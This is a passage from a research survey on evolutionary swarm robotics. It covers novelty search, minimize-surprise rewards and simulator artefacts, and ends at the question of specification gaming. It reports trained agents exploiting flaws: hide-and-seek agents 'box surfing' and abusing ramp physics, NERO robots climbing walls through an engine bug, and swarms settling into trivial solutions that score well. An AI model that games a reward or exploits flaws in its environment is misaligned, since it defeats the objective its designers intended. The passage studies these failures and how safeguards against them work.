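Searching for novelty removes the reward for slowing down in the charging task. Robots that move at a constant speed and never charge lose energy steadily from full to empty, so they average half a battery while alive, whether they drive fast or stand still. Fast and stationary groups therefore get the same descriptor, with no survivors and an energy of 0.5. The first group with a survivor is at least 0.2 away from this descriptor and gets a high novelty score. Once groups with one survivor are common, they also get low scores, and a group with two survivors scores higher.

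Lehman and Stanley had already shown how large the effect can be. They evolved a simulated robot to reach a goal in a maze with dead ends near the goal. When they scored the robot by how close to the goal it finished, 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. When they chose parents at random, 4 of 40 did. With novelty search, using the robot's final position as the descriptor, 39 of 40 did.

### Fitness, diversity and network size

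With the two-number descriptor, novelty search consistently found controllers that kept four or five of the robots alive. It scored significantly higher than fitness-based evolution and didn't get stuck in either trap.

Gathering was not a deceptive task, and fitness-based evolution did well in all but one run. Novelty search with its best descriptor reached similar scores and was ahead from about generation 5 to generation 40. During that time, many fitness-based populations still consisted of robots that stayed put or wandered at random, which at least kept them from drifting further apart.

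To compare the diversity of the behaviours, Gomes and colleagues grouped them by how the robots' average distance from the centre changed during a trial. About 40% of the candidates in fitness-based evolution fell into two groups in which the robots did not gather, compared with 10% in novelty search. Some successful swarms spread out further before coming together. These made up 0.3% of the candidates in fitness-based evolution and 5.4% in novelty search.

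The two methods also produced neural networks of different sizes. Both used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections through mutation. The table gives the average size, in neurons plus connections, of the smallest network that reached a given fitness.

| Task | Fitness reached | Size at the start | Fitness-based evolution | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
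| Gathering | 0.70 | 71 | 77.1 | 72.4 |
| Gathering | 0.85 | 71 | 83.2 | 81.7 |
| Charging | 0.40 | 107 | 127.3 | 118.4 |
| Charging | 0.90 | 107 | 145.7 | 133.9 |

The differences are statistically significant but modest, and in the gathering task they shrink as the scores rise. In the charging task, only about a third of the fitness-based runs came near the top score, so the figure of 145.7 presumably covers fewer runs than the figure beside it. Gomes and colleagues think that fitness-based evolution settles early on whichever network is scoring best, even if it is larger than necessary, while novelty search keeps trying simple ones.

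### Gathering at the walls

The best fitness-based swarms nearly always gathered in the same way. The robots drove in large circles and stopped when they met. If the cluster stayed small, they left it after a while and started circling again.

Novelty search often found this too, but it also found swarms that used the walls. In one, the robots drove straight ahead until they reached a wall, then waited there or followed it, and formed a cluster when they met. In another, they followed the wall before curving away through the middle of the arena, where they eventually formed a loose group.

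Fitness-based evolution did not find these strategies. The score depends only on where the robots are at the end, so a finished wall strategy is not penalized for its detour. But robots that have learned to drive to the walls and not yet to meet there finish far apart, often on opposite sides of the arena, and selection removes them. Gomes and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment in which robots had evolved to use walls to gather, although cockroaches do this.

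In the charging task, novelty search found no new kind of strategy. The best controllers from every method first searched for the station and then took turns in one of three ways. In some groups, a charging robot wandered off when another approached. In others, it left but circled the station until its energy ran low. In the third kind of group, a robot charged until it had enough energy, moved a short distance away and stood almost still until it needed to charge again. Standing still had ruined many of the fitness-based runs, but it saves energy once the robots know where the station is.

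### Who decides what counts as different

Novelty search found the wall strategies when the descriptor recorded the robots' average distance from the centre of the group, which changes a great deal when robots drive to the wall. When Gomes and colleagues recorded the number of separate clusters instead, they got swarms in which robots changed that number by following one another in circles, and ended up in a single moving line. The designers hadn't asked for either behaviour, but their choice of descriptor made one or the other more likely.

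The choice of descriptor can also make the search fail. For the charging task, the researchers tried a longer descriptor that added the robots' average speed and average distance from the station. Scores fell significantly. In nearly every region of behaviour the search explored, at most one robot survived. Finding a new combination of speed and distance is much easier than keeping another robot alive, so the algorithm kept exploring groups that moved in new ways but still died.

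Novelty search can work with long descriptors, so length alone doesn't explain the problem in the charging task. The best descriptor for gathering had 100 numbers, and Lehman and Stanley still solved their maze with 400. Both descriptors recorded the robots' positions over time, which mattered for the task and which the robots could change only gradually. The charging descriptor included speed, which could vary freely even when every robot died.

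Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the descriptor biases the search, and two of their tests show how much the search's success depends on the descriptor and the surroundings. When they used the fitness score as the descriptor, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39, because robots in quite different places could be equally far from the goal and so get the same score. When they removed two outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always finish somewhere new by driving off into the empty space outside. Fitness-based evolution succeeded in 2 of 100 runs in the same open maze.

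The two-number descriptor for charging also contained information about the goal. Gomes and colleagues describe it as closely related to the fitness function, and its first number, the share of survivors, accounts for nine-tenths of the maximum fitness. The algorithm no longer rewarded robots for surviving in greater numbers, but the researchers had still chosen survival as one of the two measures it used to compare behaviors.

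### Descriptors without a designer

Several researchers have tried to remove the need for the designer to make this choice. A related family of methods collects solutions that are good and different from one another, and *AutoQD* (2025) calls their reliance on hand-made descriptors a "fundamental limitation".

In *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, Gomes and Christensen (2013) built descriptors from the robots' own sensor readings and motor commands, which are available in any robot task. They repeated the charging task with three robots and ten runs per method. All the versions with novelty did better than fitness alone. The hand-made descriptor scored highest, though not significantly higher than the best generic one, which averaged the readings over five-second windows. That generic descriptor did significantly better than one that averaged them over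 the whole trial, so the researchers still had to choose the window length.

A general-purpose descriptor can also miss differences that are obvious to a person. In *How Swarms Differ*, Jesus and Kuckling (2026) applied one of Gomes and Christensen's measures, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), to the positions and velocities of simulated moving points. A swarm that gathered and a swarm that dispersed were 0.02 apart, while two standard versions of flocking were 0.08 apart. Novelty search with that descriptor would give a dispersing swarm a low novelty score if earlier swarms had gathered. Other combinations of features and measures did better, but with each of the four feature sets, a classifier correctly identified at most half of the test samples.

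In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the descriptor from videos of eight simulated robots. They ran novelty search three times with this descriptor and three times with five hand-made measures, such as average speed and scatter. Each search returned ten behaviours. With the learned descriptor, an average of two behaviours per search had the swarm spread out to cover the arena, while the searches with hand-made measures found none.

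People still made choices when they set up the training. Mattson and colleagues trained the network to treat rotated and cropped copies of a video as the same behaviour, and gave it three frames from the second half of each simulation. The network can therefore fail to distinguish two swarms that reach the same formation by different routes. Half of the behaviours it returned were ones the researchers call random, such as robots crashing into walls or not moving, and a person had to pick out the useful ones. Other systems involve people earlier by asking them which behaviours look alike.

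### Putting fitness back

Gomes and colleagues also combined novelty with fitness in two ways. One used a weighted sum, with 75% of the weight on novelty. The other selected for novelty only among groups that met a minimum fitness, which rose gradually as the population improved. With the longer charging descriptor, both did significantly better than novelty alone, because groups no longer scored well just for running out of power in new ways. Neither method seemed to get caught in the traps, even though both used fitness.

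With the two-number descriptor, the combinations and pure novelty search reached similar scores. (A later passage in the paper reports significantly higher scores for the combinations, without saying for which descriptor.) This similarity was to be expected, since that descriptor already directed the search towards survival. Gomes and Christensen kept 30% of the weight on fitness in all their novelty runs, including those with generic descriptors. Combining novelty with fitness is now common enough that *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) defines it as a separate problem from pure novelty search. Another way to avoid a task score is to reward a swarm for predicting its own sensor readings.

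The charging experiment is good evidence against choosing parents by task score alone. It is weaker evidence that a designer can do without an objective, because Gomes and colleagues still used the fitness function to pick the best controller from each run, and their most successful descriptor contained most of the same information.

Novelty search is therefore mainly a process helper, and it can't correct a function that ranks the wrong behaviour first. If Ramos and colleagues had searched for novel flocks and then picked the winner by their neighbour-based score, a split flock could still have scored the same as a whole one. But they would have had a wider variety of flocks to look at before choosing.

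## Swarms rewarded for predicting their own sensors

Novelty search replaces the task score with a descriptor that somebody has to choose, but a method called minimize surprise needs neither. Each robot has two neural networks. The actor sets the robot's movements, and the predictor forecasts its sensor readings at the next time step. Fitness depends only on forecast accuracy. Hamann (2014), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors by Minimizing Surprise*, reported that swarms evolved this way disperse, gather and flock, although the fitness function has no term for these behaviours.

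The method borrows loosely from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that brains constantly try to reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. Critics object that the easiest way to avoid surprises is to sit in a dark room where nothing changes, which animals don't do. Friston's answer to this "dark-room problem" is that a dark room would surprise an animal that doesn't expect one. Robots that start with random networks have no such expectations, so they could evolve to keep their sensor readings constant.

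Hamann's *Evolving Prediction Machines* describes the first simulations, in which 20 agents moved around a ring. Each agent had four sensors that detected whether others were nearby, and at every step it had to either keep going or reverse. Prediction was easiest on very crowded rings, where the sensors nearly always detected another agent, and on very empty ones, where they rarely did. The best predictors got about 92% of readings right on the shortest ring and 91% on the longest, but only 83% on one of medium length.

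### A score for correct forecasts

The fitness function has stayed almost the same since. The version that Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, use is equivalent to

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{TNR}\sum_{t,\,n,\,r}\left|\,p_{tnr} - s_{tnr}\right|$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps, $N$ the number of robots and $R$ the number of sensors on each. At step $t$, sensor $r$ on robot $n$ reads $s_{tnr}$, and the forecast for it is $p_{tnr}$. The score is 1 minus the average error, so perfect forecasts earn 1.

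Most of the experiments used 100 identical robots on a square grid whose opposite edges were joined. At each step, a robot moved one cell forward or made a quarter turn. It had 14 sensors, one for each cell around it in a block three cells wide that reached two cells ahead and two behind. Each sensor read 1 if another robot was in the cell it covered and 0 if not.

Suppose a robot predicts that the two cells ahead and the two behind will be full and the other ten empty. In the middle of a long line with no robots alongside, it gets all 14 right and scores 1. If its sensors detect one robot beside the line, it scores 13/14, or 0.93. At the end of the line, facing inwards, it wrongly predicts two robots behind it and scores 12/14, or 0.86. Among robots scattered at random on a 15 × 15 grid, the same prediction would score only about 0.53.

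### Making the surroundings predictable

A swarm can raise its prediction score by forecasting better or by making its surroundings easier to forecast. The score does not directly reward the actor network, but that network survives only if the predictor network paired with it forecasts well. A robot's surroundings consist of other robots with the same two networks, so a mutation that makes one robot stay put makes its neighbours stay put too.

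Kaiser and Hamann (2019), in *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise*, didn't allow robots to stand still, because they expected that to produce uninteresting behaviour. The robots evolved two ways of staying in place anyway. One was to drive against an occupied cell, since the simulator ignored any move into it. This locks a line in place when its end robots face inwards. On the larger of two grids, robots in swarms that formed lines chose to move forward in 97% of the last 200 steps but moved in fewer than 2%. The other was to keep turning on the spot. Turning works well in a regular lattice, which looks the same to a robot after every quarter turn.

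The table shows how often each pattern appeared in 50 runs per grid, with the average score in brackets.

| Pattern | 15 × 15 grid (44% of cells full) | 20 × 20 grid (25% full) |
|---|---|---|
| Several separate clusters | 44% (0.70) | 6% (0.73) |
| Clusters joined to one another | 16% (0.70) | none |
| One single cluster | 12% (0.70) | none |
| Lines of three or more | 20% (0.71) | 25% (0.83) |
| Pairs facing each other | 2% (0.71) | 27% (0.82) |
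| Diagonal lattice | 6% (0.75) | none |
| Scattered robots with few or no neighbours | none | 42% (0.78) |

Kaiser and Hamann created these categories after seeing the results, and labelled each swarm by the pattern it most resembled. Some of the labels fit loosely. In the swarms labelled as lines on the smaller grid, only half of the robots were in a line.

On the larger grid, lines and pairs scored higher than scattering, but scattering was the most common result. Scattering also takes little skill. Robots that spun where they started and always predicted empty cells would score about 0.75 on that grid, because three-quarters of the cells are empty. The scattered swarms averaged 0.78. The scattered runs are search failures in the same sense as the motionless rose, at least by the prediction score, which ranks lines above scattering.

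To see how much of this variety comes from evolution, Kaiser and Hamann compared the evolved swarms with the best of 5,000 random pairs of networks, the same number that one evolutionary run tests. The best random pairs scored lower on every grid, but their mix of patterns was not significantly different at 18 of the 20 grid sizes. Selecting for prediction clearly mattered, because unselected random pairs gave a different mix on almost every grid. Repeated mutation and selection seem to have mattered more for the patterns that need exact positions. Lines, pairs and squares were most common after evolution, and on grids of 19 × 19 or larger the evolved swarms got more of their robots into the pattern.

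### Sensors that favoured lines or scattering

Kaiser and Hamann tried three sensor layouts, with 20 runs each, before settling on 14 sensors. The choice of layout made a large difference on the 20 × 20 grid.

| Cells a robot could sense | Scattered | Squares | Pairs | Lines | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 around it | 75% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 6 in front of it | 0% | 0% | 35% | 65% | 0% |
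| 14 ahead, behind and beside it | 40% | 0% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 10% |

In the square pattern, robots stand on every second cell in each direction. A 20 × 20 grid has room for exactly 100 robots in this pattern, and with the eight-cell layout none would detect another, whichever way it faced. A robot that always predicted "empty" would therefore earn the maximum score. Robots that sense only what is in front of them probably do better in lines and pairs because a robot pushing against a neighbour keeps sensing the same cells, which it would not do if it were spinning.

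Kaiser and Hamann chose the 14-cell sensor layout because it produced a variety of patterns on both grids. So although the reward doesn't specify a task, they selected the sensors partly by looking at what evolved.

### Robots that stay where nothing changes

Rules against stopping did not prevent the dark room problem. Some agents on Hamann's ring repeatedly reversed direction and so stayed in place. On the grids, almost every robot had settled in one cell after about 100 of the 500 time steps.

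Kaiser and Hamann's other safeguard in 2019 was to avoid very full and very empty grids, where robots could score well by spinning in place and predicting that all the neighbouring cells, or none of them, would be full. When they later tried a wider range of densities, the fullest grids produced only packed groups, and the emptiest produced only pairs and scattered robots. The highest typical score, 0.93, came from a 29 × 29 grid, where predicting "empty" for randomly placed robots would already earn 0.88.

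How often the trivial solution occurred depends on what counts as trivial. Swarms of scattered robots with hardly any other robots in view made up 42% of runs on the 20 × 20 grid and none on the 15 × 15 grid. If any swarm that stops moving counts, nearly all runs ended in the trivial solution. Kaiser and Hamann, in *Evolution of Diverse Swarm Behaviors with Minimal Surprise*, concede that if an environment has a trivial behaviour that lets robots predict successfully straight away, most runs will end in it. The designer then has to find an environment without such a behaviour, which offsets some of the effort saved by not writing a task score.

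Other remedies change the reward. *Evolving Collective Behaviors With Diverse But Predictable Sensor States* (2015) describes a version that also rewards agents for visiting many different combinations of sensor readings. It produced a wider range of behaviours on the ring. But it requires counting the combinations, and Kaiser (2022) points out in *The Predicting Swarm* that continuous sensors have infinitely many.

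Kaiser tested two further additions to the reward with five simulated robots whose batteries could not last a whole trial. The robots started in a safe zone, and the only charger was under a light at the far end of a zone with obstacles. One addition was a curiosity term. Once a robot's readings had stayed the same for 150 steps, its maximum reward per step began to fall, reaching zero after 350 steps. The other addition rewarded a robot for being near the light, and this reward grew as its battery ran down.

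In all ten runs with the reward for approaching the light, the robots went there early and stayed. The 50 runs with the curiosity term, across five versions of the environment, gave more varied results. In a few, the robots moved between the zones as their batteries ran down. In five, they failed to recharge, usually because they drove in circles in the safe zone until their batteries were empty. Some of the robots that Gomes and colleagues evolved by task score did much the same. *Evolving Dynamic Collective Behaviors by Minimizing Surprise* (2023) describes all the method's earlier behaviours as static or repetitive, and presents the first more changeable ones as preliminary.

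### Fixing the forecasts in advance

A designer who wants a particular pattern can fix some of the predictor's outputs. The robots then score well only if they arrange themselves so that the fixed forecasts come true. To get lines, Kaiser and Hamann fixed the forecasts for the two cells ahead and the two behind at "full" and let the other ten evolve. They then also fixed those ten at "empty".

| Forecasts fixed in advance | Lines on the 15 × 15 grid | Lines on the 20 × 20 grid |
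|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% |
| 4 of 14 | 36% | 90% |
| All 14 | 100% | 100% |

When four forecasts were fixed, the other 64% of runs on the smaller grid ended in some kind of cluster. A robot inside a cluster also has neighbours ahead and behind, so the four forecasts were correct there too, and the predictor only had to learn to forecast the additional neighbours.

With all 14 forecasts fixed, the typical best score under the same formula was 0.85 on the smaller grid and 0.88 on the larger, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 when the predictor was free to evolve. In free runs that formed lines, the predictors had learned nearly the same forecasts as the fixed ones, so free evolution could presumably have reached the higher scores. How often each pattern appeared in the free runs is therefore better evidence of how easy it was to find than of how predictable it was.

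Fixing the forecasts reintroduces a task specification. Once all 14 are fixed, there is nothing left to predict, and the fitness function measures how closely each robot's surroundings match a template. Kaiser and Hamann call this an indirect way of specifying a task-specific reward. It is convenient for simple patterns, because the designer only has to describe what one robot should see and each robot can check its own score. It suits only tasks in which the right view is similar for every robot and changes little over time, so delivering objects to a nest would be hard to specify this way.

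A local template can also omit something the designer cares about. The template for lines is relative to each robot's heading, so it is the same for horizontal and vertical lines, and swarms on square grids formed both, often in the same swarm. Kaiser and Hamann influenced the direction by changing the arena instead. On a grid 11 cells wide and 18 high, 100 robots can form nine complete horizontal rings with one robot left over. Mostly horizontal lines appeared in 42% of runs and mostly vertical ones in 4%.

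In another test, Kaiser and Hamann fixed all 14 forecasts at "full" to make the robots gather, and compared the results with an ordinary fitness function based on the robots' average distance from the centre of the group. On the 20 × 20 grid, the ordinary function produced a single cluster in 60% of runs, compared with 26% for the fixed forecasts. Two-thirds of the swarms with fixed forecasts formed several clusters, although more of their robots were in clusters than with the ordinary function.

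Kaiser and Hamann explain that clusters can score well under a local template even when they are far apart. Ramos and colleagues also got split flocks by scoring robots on their neighbours, but here splitting lowers the score, because robots at the edge of a cluster see empty cells and small clusters have proportionally more edge. By the formula, one block of 10 × 10 robots would score 0.81, and four separate blocks of 5 × 5 would score 0.63. However, the template score doesn't improve as robots approach one another until they are within two cells. A score based on distance to the centre improves with every step closer, which probably made the single group easier to find.

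### Damage, noise and physical robots

Some of the evolved swarms could repair a damaged pattern, although the score did not reward repair. Kaiser and Hamann removed 12 robots from one area of a simulated swarm that had 82% of its robots in lines. The share in lines fell to 69%, then recovered to 80% over another 500 steps. When they instead moved the robots from that area to random places, the share recovered to an average of 84% over 20 trials. A diagonal lattice recovered less well after robots were removed. It needs 112 robots to cover the 15 × 15 grid, and the swarm had too few even before the removal. In two of three tests, the share of remaining robots in the pattern was smaller at the end than just after the removal. Kaiser and Hamann tested only one evolved controller for each pattern, so it is unclear how many of the others could repair theirs.

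Unreliable sensors made the results more uniform. On the 20 × 20 grid, swarms scattered in 40% of runs with perfect sensors, in 80% when each reading had a 5% chance of being wrong, and in all 20 runs when that chance was 15%. A single false reading can make a robot in a line turn and break the line, but it hardly affects a robot that has no neighbours.

For more realistic tests, Kaiser and Hamann used the Thymio II, a small two-wheeled robot. In a detailed simulation with ten of them, most swarms ended up standing still or turning on the spot. Many of the stationary robots had driven to the edge of the arena or up to another robot, where a program that Kaiser and Hamann had added to prevent crashes stopped them. Occupied cells had blocked movement in the same way on the grid. Random networks produced more varied behaviour than evolved ones, but their predictions were much worse.

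The physical experiment used four robots in an arena of 2.2 by 2.9 metres, scattered with small wooden cubes they could push. The algorithm ran on the robots, coordinated by a fifth robot outside the arena, and tried 350 candidates for ten seconds each. Kaiser and Hamann carried out five runs of about 65 minutes and discarded one because of connection errors. In three of the remaining four, the robots drove in circles. They had pushed the cubes out of the way early on, so their sensors had almost nothing to detect. In the fourth, they drove backwards. In simulation, robots that drove backwards kept going until the safety program stopped them at the edge of the arena.

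The typical best score was 0.91, so prediction improved on real hardware. But a robot can circle or reverse alone, so neither behaviour is a group strategy. Kaiser and Hamann tested the lines, lattices and repairs only in simulation.

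## Group strategies that depended on the simulator

The lines on Kaiser and Hamann's grid held together partly because the simulator ignored any move into an occupied cell. On a real floor, the robots' wheels might slip, or one robot might shove another aside. A simulator artefact is a feature of the simulation with no physical counterpart, and a group that relies on one will probably fail when it is built with real robots.

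### What happens when simulated robots meet

Jakobi (1997) explained in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* why every simulator has some arbitrary features. A simulator's designers model some interactions carefully, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. But the simulation has to produce a result in every situation, so the designers make up values and rules for the rest.

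Several differences between a multi-robot simulator and reality concern contact. The program moves the robots in small time steps, so two bodies can overlap before it registers a collision. It then has to separate them, and the correction can add energy that a real collision would not. Lehman and colleagues describe this happening to single soft-bodied creatures, which sank slightly into the ground between steps and vibrated across it when the simulator pushed them out. Other simulators leave out friction, so robots that would jam against each other slide past.

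Simulated sensing is often too good as well. The simulator in *Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms* (2024) computes what each robot senses from a list of every robot within range. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, one sensor gave each robot the percentage of the swarm within 25 cm, and the researchers did not base their sensors on any specific hardware. When Mattson and colleagues tested the forward infrared sensor on their physical robots, it missed another robot 25 cm away half the time.

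Evolutionary algorithms find simulator errors because they try so many controllers. In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019) ran 3.9 million simulations over 20 evolutionary runs, about 195,000 per run. An error that occurred once in 10,000 simulations would turn up about 20 times in such a run. If the error raised the score, the algorithm would copy the controller that triggered it, and later mutations could make the error occur more reliably. In a homogeneous group, every robot gets the same mutation at once, so a strategy that needs several robots doesn't have to evolve separately in each.

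### The robots that walked up walls

*NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives* (NERO) is a 2005 video game in which robot characters evolve while people play. Players could put walls around the robots to teach them to find their way past obstacles. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that took them straight up the walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots learned to walk around walls.

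Each robot could climb a wall without help, so wall climbing was not a group strategy even when many robots did it. The story also lacks a scoring formula and a count of runs. It is good evidence that evolution can find a bug the developers didn't know about, but it isn't evidence about cooperation.

### A swarm that could not collide properly

First-hand reports of swarms whose robots exploited a simulator error together are rare. The clearest comes from Mattson and colleagues, who searched for new behaviours with eight robots and found one artefact of each kind.

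The robots' controller had only four numbers: a forward speed and a turning speed for when the robot's sensor detected another robot, and a second pair for when it didn't. Three searches in the simulator's default version, where contact was frictionless, returned 18 behaviours that looked organised. Of these behaviours, three were wall-following, in which robots slid along the edge of the arena, and three were milling, in which the whole swarm circled its own centre in a loose crowd. None of these six worked on the physical robots.

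A robot can slide along a wall alone, so wall-following is the same kind of case as NERO. Milling, which needs a swarm, led to many head-on collisions, in which the simulated robots slipped past one another but the real ones got stuck. When Mattson and colleagues corrected the simulator, three further searches found neither wall-following nor milling. They had changed the robots' speed limits and outline as well as the friction, so the searches alone don't prove that friction was responsible, but the collisions they saw with the real robots suggest that it was.

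The search in this example rewarded novelty, so the swarm had no task score to exploit. The simulator's faulty physics made more behaviours possible, and a search for novelty may be especially likely to find them because physically impossible movements differ from ordinary ones.

Such artefacts may not be rare, even though there are few other examples. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* that most research on evolved swarms has taken place entirely in simulation, so a swarm that relied on unrealistic collisions may have gone unnoticed.

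### Ramps and boxes in hide-and-seek

A much better-known case involves teams that did not evolve. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. They used reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues did for their soccer players, instead of breeding from a population of networks. "We aren't doing evolution in this environment," Baker told Quanta Magazine, though he saw similar patterns.

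One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 96 of 240 steps, the seekers could not move while the hiders prepared, and neither team scored.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began "box surfing". A seeker brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter.

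Box surfing worked because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent that gripped the box it stood on therefore moved the box too. A person standing on a crate can't move it this way, because they have nothing outside the crate to push against.

Agents also exploited faults in how the simulator handled ramps. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists two examples from OpenAI's announcement. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders also occasionally picked up a box and ran away with it forever, but that required no fault in the physics.

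A single agent could carry out any of these tricks, so they resemble NERO more than milling, even though the whole team shared the reward. The defence involved more teamwork. The hiders countered box surfing by locking the boxes before building a shelter. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a hider playing alone, and teams of three locked 36% more.

### Nine robots and a frisbee

If a swarm's strategy depends on an artefact of the simulator, its score should fall on physical robots. Jones and colleagues measured such a fall with nine small wheeled robots that had to push a frisbee towards one end of a 2-metre-long arena. The score was the frisbee's average speed towards that end, divided by a robot's top speed of 13 cm/s.

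The robots carried enough computing power to run the evolution themselves. While they pushed the frisbee, they simulated the whole swarm in the background, and every two minutes each robot switched to the best controller it had found. At the end of the 16-minute runs, the average score was 0.205 in simulation and 0.085 with the real robots, a loss of 59%. The real frisbee moved at about 1.1 cm/s, compared with 2.7 cm/s in simulation.

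The physical score was lower in 19 of the 20 runs, which would hardly ever happen by chance, so the overall loss is real, although its size is uncertain. The difference was statistically significant in only two runs, and Jones and colleagues attribute the rest to sampling error. Sampling error could explain the difference in any one run, because each physical score came from a single two-minute period.

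Several explanations for the lower scores on physical robots don't involve a simulator artefact. The algorithm selected controllers that did well in noisy trials, so some had probably been lucky and would have scored lower if tested again in the same simulator. The physical robots also ran a mixture of related controllers, because each robot loaded its own best one. And a simulator can be inaccurate without giving controllers anything to exploit.

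Duarte and colleagues found the cause of one such loss with eight small boats on a body of water connected to the Tagus in Lisbon. Each boat had to stay 20 metres from its nearest neighbour. In simulation, the boats missed that distance by about 1 metre. On the water, the best controller missed it by about 2 metres, and two others did considerably worse. The controllers held their positions by circling slowly, and the real boats made wider circles than the simulated ones. Circling is a reasonable way for a boat to stay in place, so the problem was an inaccurate model of the boats' motion rather than an impossible strategy.

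In another task, monitoring an area, the boats did significantly better on the water than in simulation, because some of them were faster than their simulated versions. A performance gap in either direction therefore shows only that the simulator differs from the real world. To show that a swarm exploited a simulator artefact, researchers have to identify the feature it relied on, correct it in the simulator and check that the behaviour disappears or loses its advantage.

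### Varying the simulator

One safeguard is to make the errors unreliable. Jakobi proposed randomly varying the arbitrary parts of a simulation, so that a controller can't do consistently well by depending on them. Suppose, as an invented example, that one strategy scores 90 when robots slide past each other and 10 when they jam, while another scores 60 either way. In a simulator without friction, the first strategy wins. If a share $p$ of the trials is frictionless, its average is

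$$90p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 80p$$

which is above 60 only if $p$ is greater than 0.625. With friction in half of the trials, it averages 50 and loses.

Jakobi tested the method on single robots. One performed a simple memory task, and another used a camera to tell a triangle from a square and steered towards the triangle. Both worked very reliably outside the simulator, even though the simulations were crude. The hundred successes of Quinn's three-robot team are encouraging for groups, since those controllers had also evolved in a simulator whose settings varied.

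Duarte and colleagues varied the number of boats, their top speed, the sensor errors and the water currents in simulation. On the days of the experiment, the real boats drifted at an average of 0.2 m/s, twice as fast as in the simulations, yet they travelled between waypoints about as well as the simulated boats. It is hard to say how much the variation contributed without comparable controllers from a fixed simulator.

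Variation also protects only against errors that designers know about or happen to cover. Even if NERO's developers had varied the height and position of every wall, the robots could still have climbed them.

### Keeping robots apart

Another approach is to avoid the situations that a simulator handles worst. Jones and colleagues compared recorded and simulated movements and found that they differed most in collisions. They therefore gave every robot a fixed program that overrode the evolved controller to turn the robot away from obstacles. They also adjusted the simulator's friction to match the recordings and added ten times as much random movement as they had measured on the robots.

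Duarte and colleagues put the safeguard into the fitness function. They multiplied every score by

$$S = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\min(3, d)}{3}$$

where $d$ is the closest that any two boats came during the trial, in metres. If two boats came within 1 metre of each other even once, the group kept only 40% of its score. The main purpose was to protect the boats from damage, but it also kept selection away from strategies that relied on contact.

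A collision-avoidance program can become part of a group strategy. Jones and colleagues analysed one evolved controller in simulation and found that a single robot could not reliably push the frisbee straight, but two could. When the frisbee drifted to one side, they steered it back by changing how they pushed, while the avoidance program kept them apart. Nobody had designed the program to help with pushing. The physical robots also had it, so the strategy did not depend on a simulator artefact.

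Mattson and colleagues' robots got into formation partly by bumping into one another, so the team couldn't rule out collisions and made them easier to predict instead. A printed shield around each robot stopped other robots from jamming its wheels, and a new laser sensor detected other robots up to 2 metres away. The team also cut the top speed from 20 to 9 cm/s, slow enough for the robots to almost always detect one another in time.

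### Testing on robots

A more realistic simulator can reveal some problems without tests on real robots. *Evolving Multi-Objective Neural Network Controllers for Robot Swarms* (2023) describes moving controllers from a simple simulator to a more detailed one. The robots ran into one another, tipped over and stayed stuck unless the researchers slowed them down. But even a detailed simulator leaves things out. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) lists changing light, uneven friction and communication delays among the complications that appeared only with real robots.

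Mattson and colleagues used physical tests to correct the simulator before searching for behaviours. They deliberately crashed robots into walls and into one another, then adjusted the simulated friction until the simulated collisions looked like the real ones. When the simulation and reality differed, they changed whichever was easier to fix, the robots or the software. The table shows how many of the behaviours they found could be reproduced on the robots.

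| Simulator | Behaviours tested | Worked at the first attempt | Worked within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| Corrected | 30 | 20 | 27 |

Half of the behaviours in the second row came from searches with hand-made descriptors, which Mattson and colleagues did not try in the default simulator. With the learned descriptor alone, all 15 behaviours from the corrected simulator worked within three attempts, so the corrected simulator still has the advantage. Because they made nearly all the corrections together, it is unclear which mattered most. They also judged success by whether the swarm as a whole behaved as expected, without comparing the paths of individual robots.

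Robots can also correct some of a simulator's errors themselves. O'Dowd, Studley and Winfield, in *The Distributed Co-Evolution of an On-Board Simulator and Controller*, gave each of ten foraging robots its own simulator, in which it evolved its controllers. When robots met, they exchanged simulators along with a record of how well they were foraging in reality. Simulators that produced good foragers could then spread through the swarm. The simulators adapted to the position of a real lamp that could guide robots to the nest. The method works only when the foraging score depends on how accurately the simulator models the surroundings. If robots forage equally well whether or not their simulators have the lamp in the right place, selection can't favor the more accurate simulators.

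## Are these cases specification gaming by a group?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

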